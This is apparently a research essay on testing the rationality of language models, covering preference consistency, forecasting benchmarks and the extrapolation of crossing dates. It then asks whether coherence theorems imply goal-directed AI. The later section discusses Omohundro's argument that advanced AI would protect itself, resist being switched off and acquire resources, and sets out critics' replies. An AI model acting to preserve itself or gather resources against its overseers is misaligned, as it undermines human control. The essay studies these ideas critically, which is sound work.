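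The problems had only two goods and relatively few budgets, which makes a high score less impressive. In the example above, a shopper who divided the money at random would contradict themselves only one time in nine. More budgets would detect more random shoppers, but not someone who always spends half the money on each good, because that rule gives a perfect CCEI of 1 at any prices. A model could follow it without having any preference between apples and bread. Andrews suggests using more goods and more budgets, which is much easier with models than with people. Wen later found that GPT models complied with GARP substantially less when told to act as, for instance, a biotechnology expert or an economist.

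### Beliefs and preferences together

A model could have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail to use its probabilities when it chooses. Andrews proposes testing probabilities and preferences together with a theorem by Echenique and Saito. The tester offers contracts that each pay $1 in one state of the world, such as rain or no rain, and checks whether one set of beliefs and one risk-averse (or risk-neutral) utility function can explain all the purchases.

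| Budget | Price of rain contract | Price of dry contract | Rain contracts bought | Dry contracts bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $0.60 | $0.40 | 12 | 7 |
| $30 | $0.40 | $0.60 | 21 | 36 |

These purchases obey GARP. With $30 the buyer could have afforded the first portfolio, but with $10 they couldn't have afforded the second, so the choices don't contradict each other. The purchases still fail the joint test. A risk-averse buyer takes more rain contracts at 60 cents than dry ones at 40 cents only if they think the chance of rain is at least 60%. The second purchase implies they think it is at most 40%. If both purchases are about the same day and the buyer has learned nothing new, no single belief about the chance of rain is consistent with both.

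As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had given this test to language models. The closest evidence comes from Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that those probabilities didn't fully explain the models' choices.

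## How far can the trends be extrapolated?

Forecasting is the only test with both several years of model scores and a strong human baseline. It also seems to be the only one with a published crossing date, the date when the models' trend line meets the human score. These projections have been fairly accurate so far, though partly by luck.

### Calculating a crossing date

The simplest method divides the gap between the best model and the human baseline by the models' yearly improvement:

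Crossing date = date of the latest model score + gap / improvement per year

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) gives difficulty-adjusted Brier scores from ForecastBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 0.117. A year later, an early version of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102, which was 0.015 better but still 0.017 behind the superforecasters. At that pace, closing the remaining gap would take 0.017 / 0.015 = 1.13 years, or almost 14 months from October 2025, which would put parity in late November 2026.

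The date depends heavily on the slope:

| Improvement per year | Months to close the gap | Crossing date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.010 | 20.4 | June 2027 |
| 0.012 | 17.0 | March 2027 |
| 0.015 | 13.6 | November 2026 |
| 0.020 | 10.2 | August 2026 |
| 0.030 | 6.8 | April 2026 |

If progress is 0.005 a year slower than expected, parity comes almost seven months later, but if it is 0.005 a year faster, parity comes only about three months earlier. Small errors in the scores also change the forecast. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 0.114 instead of 0.117, the slope would have been 0.012 and the forecast date for parity would have been March 2027.

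A line fitted to many models is less sensitive to any one score. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the best models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year. The leader, GPT-4.5, was 0.020 behind the superforecasters, and dividing that gap by the yearly rate gives 15 months. Parity would then come in May 2026 if counted from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, or in January 2027 if counted from the October report. The institute's own date was November 2026, probably because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through the leader's score. A line with that slope that reaches the superforecasters' 0.081 in November 2026 would have been at 0.109 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 was well ahead of that trend, with a score of 0.101.

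### How the projections fared

The table compares the two sets of published projections for ForecastBench with what happened. The brackets give 95% intervals where the institute published them.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 projection | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) |
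| January 2026 projection | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) |
| Outcome | AI drew level in May 2026 | An AI system first ranked ahead in late June 2026 | No significant difference in July 2026; superforecasters 0.1 index points ahead in autumn |

Both projections put overall parity later than parity on either type of question because different models led on each type. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two types, so a single system has to do well on both to match the superforecasters overall.

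The January projections for the two question types were off by only one or two months. The projected overall date also looks accurate, whether we count the statistical tie that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July or wait for an AI system to take first place. But the intervals were almost two years wide, so many other outcomes would have fallen within them.

The projections came true mostly through systems unlike the models in the October 2025 analysis, which had basic prompts and no access to news. The institute then opened the benchmark to outside teams, and the systems that reached parity were mostly specialized ones that searched for information and combined several forecasts. In August 2026, ForecastBench's own models typically remained well behind on market questions, even when their prompts included the market price. If the projections had covered only simply prompted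 models, they would probably have been too early.

Extrapolating from a few scores can produce large errors, as the Metaculus contests show. In the four contests up to mid-2025, the bot team's score against the professionals fell from −11.3 to −20.03. A straight line fitted to the four scores falls by 3.5 points per quarter and gives about −30 for early 2026, but the actual score was −1.25. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about −7.8 to 0.8, so the four scores were too noisy to establish a trend in either direction. Metaculus points out that the bots' true score could have been −15 in all four contests.

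The sudden improvement appeared on all three types of question. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bots' score rose from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions, and from −23.2 to 3.5 on numeric ones. The samples are small, especially the nine multiple-choice questions in spring, but a change in the mix of question types can't explain improvements on all three.

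Metaculus also tracks how simply prompted models do on its open questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, reports that the best such model was about 16 points behind the professionals. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the synthesis projected that they would catch up in about 18 months, around June 2027.

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten used the same trend to estimate when specialized systems would catch up with top professionals. Extending the line to July and adding nine months of progress to account for the systems' extra software gave a score of about 31, compared with the professionals' 36. At 0.9 points a month, closing that gap would take five or six months, until around January 2027. But the bot team had already almost tied with the professionals in the spring contest, which closed to forecasts in April but didn't have results until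 September. The estimate could still be about right for individual forecasters, since professionals held the top four places in the summer contest.

Forecasts also differ on when ordinary chatbots will match top humans. In November 2026, Alexander expected models such as ChatGPT and Claude to do so by the end of the year, because they were about six months behind the specialized systems. The Metaculus trend suggests a date half a year later.

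### What people predicted

Before the October 2025 update, the economist Tyler Cowen correctly predicted that AI would match top human forecasters within one or two years, while the election forecaster Nate Silver said it would take 10 to 15.

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the results. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench human baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

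The institute had published its November 2026 projection four months earlier, so most respondents either hadn't seen it or expected progress to slow. One superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI. Others thought AI would win early, but for reasons unrelated to skill, such as the many data-heavy questions and the large number of systems tested. The survey asked about beating the baseline, which is harder than matching it, so none of the medians is definitely wrong yet. But the best system was only 0.1 index points behind in the autumn, so 2030 and 2033 look much too late.

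Forecasters have made the same mistake before. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about global risks and technology. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
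| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes amount to roughly one, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them. The participants weren't pessimistic about all technology. They greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

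Neither individual forecasters nor the median of all the forecasts beat a simple program that extended current trends. The program had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Still, the result is a good reason to start from the trend and require a specific argument for departing from it.

Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

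Todd's own forecasts had the same problem. In 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. One reason was that Todd had placed many forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. But most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. People have underestimated test scores in particular, so it would be a mistake to move every AI forecast forward by the same amount.

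### Scores with a limit

Todd gives another reason for the errors. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. If progress is steady on that scale, a forecaster who sees only a gain of two points will expect far too little improvement.

But a score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. A logistic curve handles both ends of the scale. It assumes that the odds of a right answer, s/(1 − s), grow by the same factor every year. Suppose a model's score rises from 10% to 20% in a year. The odds have grown from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The three methods then predict:

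| Year | Straight line | Doubling | Logistic curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| 4 | 50% | 160% | 74% |
| 5 | 60% | 320% | 87% |

Extrapolating in a straight line predicts progress that is too slow in the early years and too fast near the top of the scale. If a score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, a straight line reaches 95% after another 18 months, while a logistic curve takes a little over two years. The difference matters for consistency and transitivity tests, where the best possible score is zero violations and a straight line would eventually predict a negative number of them.

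Brier scores can only fall so far, though nobody knows where the limit is. In the January 2026 figures, the superforecasters score 0.102 − 0.017 = 0.085. If the best achievable score is 0.07, the leading models' distance from it shrank from 0.047 to 0.032 in a year, or by about a third. If that distance kept shrinking by the same fraction each year, the models would reach 0.085 in about October 2027, 11 months later than a straight-line extrapolation gives. If a perfect 0 were achievable, the same method would give February 2027.

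The July results suggest that progress hadn't slowed much, but the switch to specialized systems may have hidden a slowdown in the underlying models, so the results don't show where the limit is. The limit matters more for predicting how far AI will get ahead of people than for predicting when it will catch up.

### Size, settings and training

Many of the trends in earlier sections come from comparing models of different size or capability at about the same time. For instance, larger models update their beliefs more consistently, and more capable ones have fewer cyclic preferences. To forecast a date from such a trend, one would have to know how fast models will grow and assume that nothing else about them changes.

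That assumption often fails. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, tested 14 models on a wide range of rationality questions and found that those with fewer than 40 billion parameters couldn't reliably beat random guessing. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, used different questions, but their results show that small models can improve quickly. On three well-known reasoning tests, the 2023 model Llama 2 7B scored 0.118, where 1 is perfect. Qwen 2.5 7B, released a year later with about as many parameters, scored 0.706. That was higher than the 0.647 scored by DeepSeek V2.5, which has over 30 times as many parameters.

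Changes in how a model runs can also make scores jump suddenly. Turning on reasoning mode largely fixed Gemma's updating errors in Filbry and colleagues' protein tests. A line drawn from an older model without reasoning to a newer one with it would be much too steep to extrapolate, because developers can add reasoning mode only once. Reasoning models also don't always score higher. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of thinking and reasoning, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.77 overall and the older GPT-4o scored 0.68, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored slightly lower than its ordinary model V3.

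The measured rate of improvement also depends on the information in the prompt. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models were improving by 0.015 Brier points a year on market questions when they saw the market price, and by 0.036 when they didn't. Models that see the price can copy it and start with a good score, so they have less room to improve. The faster rate is a better measure of progress in the models' own forecasting, but it doesn't show when the best systems will overtake people.

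Scores can also rise because a model has seen the test in training. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues changed names and numbers in the same three tests. For example, one question says that a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and asks when it covers half the lake. They changed 48 days to 24. Most models scored about the same as before, and they conclude that earlier exposure to the tests hardly affected their results.

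This is a weak test, because a model that has memorized the trick (subtract one day) will solve both versions. All the scores are multiples of 1/17, which suggests there were only 17 questions, so few that even a fairly large effect could go unnoticed. Forecasting tests avoid the problem, which is another reason to trust their trends more.

### Moving scales and baselines

A published score can change even though the forecasts behind it haven't. The superforecasters made their ForecastBench forecasts in July 2024, but their published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Dominus traced the drop to the average difficulty of the questions, which enters the formula and rose by 36.9% as more questions resolved:

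April: 100 × (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) = 80.3

August: 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

The superforecasters' own adjusted score, −0.0173, was the same both times. Someone who plotted only the index would conclude that they had become worse.

The change in scale also shrinks gaps. In April, the best AI system was 4.5 index points behind the superforecasters on market questions. On August's scale, the same adjusted scores would have put it only about 3.8 points behind. But by August, Cassi's system was a point ahead, so most of the change in the gap was real. The leaderboard file also switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the Brier Index, where higher is better, on March 4, 2026. The column names stayed the same, so a program that reads the whole series without accounting for the switch will give meaningless results.

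The human baseline can also change because people use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28%. Superforecasters probably have less to gain, but even a 10% improvement would lower their score from 0.085 to 0.0765. At the January 2026 rate of progress, models would need almost seven more months to catch up. Measuring this change would require a new round of human forecasts, because the existing baseline is from 2024, but if the forecasters use AI, the new round would no longer compare AI with unaided people.

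### Can one curve cover every test?

It would be convenient to extrapolate a single rationality score that combines all the tests, and some large test batteries could provide one. *STEER* divides economic rationality into 64 elements, including Bayes' rule, transitivity and avoiding the sunk-cost fallacy. Raman and colleagues produced 24,500 multiple-choice questions for 49 of these elements and sorted them into difficulty grades from 1 to 13.

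The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, was excellent up to grade 5 and decent up to grade 7, but no better than random guessing from grade 9 up. The grades partly reflect the researchers' judgment of difficulty, and GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the questions, which may have given it an advantage. Still, a model that scores near the top on some elements and at chance on others will reach any human baseline at very different times on each. Its average score could match the human average while it was still far behind on the hardest elements.

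The average also depends on which elements count and how much weight each gets. *STEER* leaves this choice to the user, who might care only about medical decisions or about simple problems. Two users could therefore get different crossing dates from the same answers.

*Rationality Check!* covers six areas: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behavior. It compares models' scores with human scores from earlier studies. The table shows some of the results for cognitive science, where higher scores count as more rational.

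| Task | People | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Causal reasoning | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Avoiding the illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
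| Overall, including other tasks | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

All four models beat people overall, but none beat them at deductive reasoning, and three got the lowest possible score on the illusion of control. In game theory, most models did worse than people. The human scores come from many studies whose participants weren't selected for expertise, so those scores don't provide an expert baseline.

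The battery also measures much more than normative rationality. Some scores come from questionnaires in which a model describes itself, for instance as someone who enjoys thinking. The game theory tests reward a model for defecting in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, while the group behavior tests reward it for cooperating when the game has no fixed end. Both choices can be right in theory, but a model that always cooperates would do badly on the first game and well on the second.

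Zhou and colleagues found that scores in the different areas were mostly positively correlated, but their main set of models ranged from small ones with 6 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Almost any two abilities will be correlated over such a wide range, much as height and vocabulary are among children aged 5 to 15. The correlations therefore don't show that a single curve fits every area, or that the leading models, which are much closer to one another in ability, will improve on every test at the same rate.

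Evidence from newer models suggests that different aspects of rationality don't improve together. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini had more consistent preferences than the larger GPT-5.4, and Claude Fable 5 was much better at recalling facts than at knowing when to abstain. People's scores on different aspects of judgment are also only weakly correlated. A single curve would reasonably summarize the growth of general ability, but it would be a poor way to predict when models will pass experts on a particular test.

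### Where each test stands

The table treats Bayesian updating as two tests, because models do much better when the problem supplies all the numbers.

| Test | Best series | Human baseline | Status in December 2026 | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting real events | ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests, both since 2024 | 39 superforecasters in 2024; ten professionals in each Metaculus contest | The best AI systems are about level with elite humans | Good, although the ForecastBench panel is old and a small lead for either side is possible |
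| Calibration on questions with known answers | Humanity's Last Exam, since 2025 | No experts on the same questions; one volunteer on ConfidenceBench | Errors have fallen, largely because accuracy rose; models are still overconfident on hard questions | Fair for the trend, poor for the comparison with people |
| Logical consistency | Separate studies from 2023 to 2026 with different scoring | 215 specialist physicians on a similar task | Probably ahead of experts answering quickly within one conversation; large contradictions remain between conversations | Poor, because no experts took the same test |
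| Bayesian updating with all numbers given | Textbook problems in 2023 and invented proteins in 2026 | 553 medical practitioners and 67 superforecasters on textbook problems | Ahead of most experts, and at best level with a careful one | Good for textbook problems |
| Bayesian updating when the model has to judge the evidence | Five medical cases with GPT-4 in 2023 and o1-preview in 2024 | The same 553 practitioners | GPT-4 did better overall, with mixed results after positive tests; current models are untested | Poor and out of date |
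| Transitivity of preferences | Comparisons of models by capability since 2025, and budget tests since 2023 | 1,182 Dutch adults on budgets; no experts | Few cycles when options differ greatly; the order of the options still matters when they are close | Fair for models, but with no expert baseline |

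## Do coherence theorems show that rational systems have goals?

Some AI researchers have argued that a sufficiently rational system would also pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. If they are right, rising scores on coherence tests are a warning sign. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes lose things it values and get nothing in return.
2. Capable AI systems will stop losing things in this way.
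3. So capable AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility.
4. A system that maximizes expected utility pursues goals, so capable AI systems will pursue goals.

Step 3 follows from the first two, and critics have attacked each of the others.

### Where the argument comes from

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. He argued that a system that improves itself will express its goals as a utility function, act more like the rational agent of economics, protect itself and acquire resources. In a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he illustrated the need for a utility function with someone who has cyclic preferences among three cities and wastes time and energy driving in circles.

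Competitors in markets and in nature already exploit weaknesses in an agent's preferences, but only the ones they have found. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for every such weakness in itself and remove it, if that didn't take too many resources. The resulting AI could be dangerous even if its goal is harmless. For example, a chess robot can't win games once it is switched off, so it would try to prevent that.

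Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) presents several theorems about belief and choice as all pointing to expected utility. According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, the general idea is that an agent whose behavior fits no consistent ranking of outcomes must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would serve it better in at least one respect and no worse in any other.

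But Omohundro assumes goals rather than deriving them from rationality. In the talk, he defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal, and his argument is about how such a system will change. The stronger claim, that coherence alone implies goals, needs a separate defense.

### Any behavior maximizes something

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that this defense fails, because any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. We can define a utility function that gives the robot a point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway:

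U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's program produces action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Over 100 steps the robot scores 100, the highest possible total, so it maximizes expected utility. But it isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. Knowing that it maximizes *some* utility function doesn't help us predict its next twitch, because we would already have to know the robot's behavior to write the function down.

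The same trick can excuse cyclic choices. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. If the agent cares only about which food it has and how much money is left, it has lost three pennies for nothing. But it may want a banana first, a carrot next and an apple last, in which case it paid for a sequence it wanted. People often pay to end up where they started without being money-pumped, for example when they fly to Paris and back.

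Coherence therefore rules out behavior only if we assume something about what the agent can care about. Paying to end up back where it started is a mistake if the agent cares only about the final outcome, but no behavior has to be a mistake if it can care about the whole history of events. The transitivity tests in earlier sections also rely on such an assumption, because the tester treats "job A" as the same option each time it comes up.

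Defenders of the argument can get the missing assumption from the way developers train AI systems. If developers reward a system for results, such as working code, training will remove behavior that wastes effort going in circles, and is very unlikely to produce a system whose goal is to perform an exact sequence of twitches. This is a plausible reason to expect goals, and Shah agrees that people will probably build systems that have them. But it is a prediction about training that no coherence theorem implies.

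Developers could also reward something other than outcomes. *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses systems that learn to obey absolute constraints, and addresses the worry that such systems would abandon their constraints for the reasons given in coherence arguments. It replies that those arguments assume a reward that depends only on how good the outcomes are, and the proposed training uses a reward that doesn't.

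### Systems that already want something

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two objections to Shah's argument. First, a theorem can matter without ruling out any behavior, because it can still make some behaviors more likely than others. Second, whether an agent is coherent depends on what it actually wants, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior.

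In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If the program wants a good membership and a low price but weighs the two differently in each decision, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. That is true even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

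This reply requires an agent to have preferences that are distinct from its behavior. Grace illustrates the idea with two couples, each in a parked car. One couple is happy there. The other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from the outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

Pressure to become more coherent can come from the agent itself, its developers or competition with more coherent agents. Grace expects the agent to become a less conflicted version of itself. For instance, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. A more coherent agent will also waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively, much as a company does better with one chief executive than with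 three who take turns and reverse one another's decisions.

Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will have goals, because nobody knows how strong the pressure to become coherent is. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and are still incoherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to correct itself: it has to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss, want to avoid that loss and be able to change its own preferences. A chatbot that can't see its other conversations can't detect contradictions between them, and it mostly can't change its preferences if it can't change its own parameters. Its developers could still correct the next version.

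Shah and Grace disagreed less than it seemed. In the comments on Grace's post, Grace distinguished between weakly having goals, which means being drawn toward some outcomes at least sometimes, and strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Both accept that coherence can push a system from weakly having goals to strongly having them. Shah objected to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. For example, Shah questioned whether GPT-3 cared about anything.

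The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different problem in the same discussion. He thinks the theorems are true of simplified models, but nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. He compares expected utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, but real people don't have a number of health points. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but tentatively defines them by the outcomes an agent tends to bring about. Ngo argues that this defines them by behavior, so Shah's objection applies again.

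Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a good system of health points would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. Utilities could likewise be a useful summary of a model's choices without explaining much about how the model makes them. Ngo's objection weakens precise claims more than vague ones. We can see that the two couples differ without a theory of preferences, but we would need one to measure how strongly coherence pushes a particular AI system toward goals.

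### Is there a coherence theorem?

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the first step, which authors often present as a theorem. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves it. The table shows three of the main theorems.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | Any mention of losses |
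| Dutch book theorem | Probabilities that break the rules expose an agent to a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for suitable probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Gustafsson's money-pump arguments do connect violations of the axioms to losses, but they rely on debatable assumptions and are not theorems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that Gustafsson first argues for completeness and then uses it to argue for the other three axioms. If the argument for completeness fails, the other three axioms lose their support too.

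An agent with incomplete preferences may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. A gap differs from indifference in what happens when one option gets slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. (GPT-4o's choices between a car and $3,000 would be another example if it was just as undecided at $4,000.)

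A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent owns the egg:

1. The trader offers the album for the egg. The agent prefers neither, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers the egg back for the album plus a dollar. The agent doesn't prefer the album to an egg that costs a dollar, so it may accept again.

The agent now has the egg it started with and one dollar less.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg when it took the album. The second trade would leave it with the egg and a dollar less, which is worse than the egg alone, so it refuses. It keeps the album, which it doesn't consider worse than the egg, and has lost nothing. It still has no preference between the two, so its preferences remain incomplete and no utility function represents them.

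The rule can't force an agent to choose the option it likes less if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and plans for them. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent likes Z even less than Y. Since the agent's strict preferences are transitive, Z is also worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have taken X, because both remaining options are worse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen developed the idea into a formal choice rule in 2023.

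Shah replied that a theorem connecting losses to coherence is easy to prove. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap and would pay $1 to go from A to B and $1 to go from B to C. It must then demand payment to go from C back to A, or a trader could make at least $2 each time around. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than expected utility theory requires. Shah also acknowledged that giving every swap a price assumes completeness. Shah still considers the more important gap to be the one from 2018, whether an AI system has preferences at all.

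Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to predict what an AI system will do, but doesn't develop the point. In the egg example, an agent that follows Thornley's rule behaves exactly like one that slightly prefers the album.

The rule also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, which is a problem for language models. Suppose a model makes choices for the same person in two separate conversations. In one, it takes the album over the egg plus a dollar. In the other, it takes the egg over the album plus a dollar. The person ends up with the egg and the album, but the opposite choices would have given them $2 as well. The model followed the rule within each conversation, so the rule protects a system that shares memory across conversations much better than one that doesn't.

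### Would capable AI avoid exploitation?

Even if incoherent agents can lose money, it doesn't follow that AI systems will become coherent. *AI prediction case study 5* makes this objection to Omohundro, and Bales examines it in detail.

First, Bales argues that there is no money pump for continuity, one of the four axioms. An agent can violate continuity by treating some outcome as infinitely bad. It will then pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of that outcome, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed.

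Bales then compares the benefits and drawbacks of becoming immune to money pumps. The benefits are smaller than they look. To exploit an agent's cyclic preferences, someone has to know about them, want to take advantage of them and own the right things to trade. Someone who wants to cheat an AI system can also lie to it, threaten it or use better information about the stock market, and coherent preferences don't protect it from any of these.

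There are three kinds of cost:

- Effort: developers could spend the same resources on making the system better at something else, such as finance.
- Computation: *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this a serious drawback of the classical theory, which assumes that agents can update exactly and compare an exponentially large number of possible futures. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to compare. Systems can use approximations, but closer ones cost more.
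- Conflict with existing preferences: suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor without the last preference. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. The original AI would see that as paying to be worse off.

Competition doesn't always eliminate cyclic preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board will vote for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, even if each member's own ranking is consistent. Companies face intense competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, presumably because the cycles do little harm or the voting has other advantages. An AI system that takes a majority vote among several models could also have cyclic preferences.

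Bales thinks a weaker version of the argument survives. Training and competition will probably push AI systems toward expected utility, mostly in situations that come up often and where others could actually exploit a mistake. This seems about right to me given the evidence from boards and markets, but it is much weaker than step 3.

Like Shah, Bales notes that we can't predict what even a perfect maximizer will do until we know something about its utility function. If the function counts chess games won, with no limit on when, where or how many, the system has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. But we can predict this mostly because we know the goal, and knowing that the system maximizes expected utility adds little.

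### Beliefs, preferences and actions

Three of the four families of test (calibration, logical consistency and Bayesian updating) measure beliefs rather than preferences, and an ordinary weather model can pass all three. If a weather service runs a simulation 50 times from slightly different starting conditions and it rains in 30 of the runs, the service gives rain a probability of 60%. Its probabilities are consistent with one another because each is a fraction of the same 50 runs.

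Suppose air pressure falls in 20 of the runs, and it rains in 18 of those. If the pressure then actually falls, the service can discard the other 30 runs and raise the probability of rain to 18/20, or 90%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The service can also check old forecasts against the weather and adjust new ones until they are well calibrated. None of this gives the model a goal, such as making it rain or being right.

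Good scores for beliefs still matter if a system has goals for some other reason, because accurate beliefs would help it achieve them.

Transitivity is the only test about preferences, and a system can pass it without acting on its preferences. A website that sorts flights by price ranks them consistently but does nothing to make flights cheaper. A language model could likewise rank hundreds of outcomes consistently when asked and make no effort to bring about the one it ranks highest. Tests of the other expected utility axioms have the same limitation when the tester supplies the options and the choices have no consequences. To find out whether a system is goal-directed, a tester has to give it a chance to act and see whether it keeps working toward the same outcome when circumstances change.

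### What each side expects

The disagreement is partly about logic, but the positions also suggest different predictions about the future. The last column of the table gives a result that would count against each position.

| Position | Expectation for more capable systems | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omohundro | They remove their inconsistencies, protect their goals and themselves, and acquire resources | Very capable systems with goals leave costly inconsistencies in place |
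| Shah | Whether they have goals depends on how people build them, not on coherence | Systems become goal-directed whenever they become coherent, however people train them |
| Grace | Those with some goals tend to pursue them more consistently, at an unknown pace | Such systems become more capable but no more consistent |
| Thornley | They can keep preferential gaps and still avoid sure losses | Gaps disappear as capability rises, even when nobody trains them away |
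| Bales | They become more consistent mainly where situations are common or exploitation is a real risk | Consistency improves equally everywhere |

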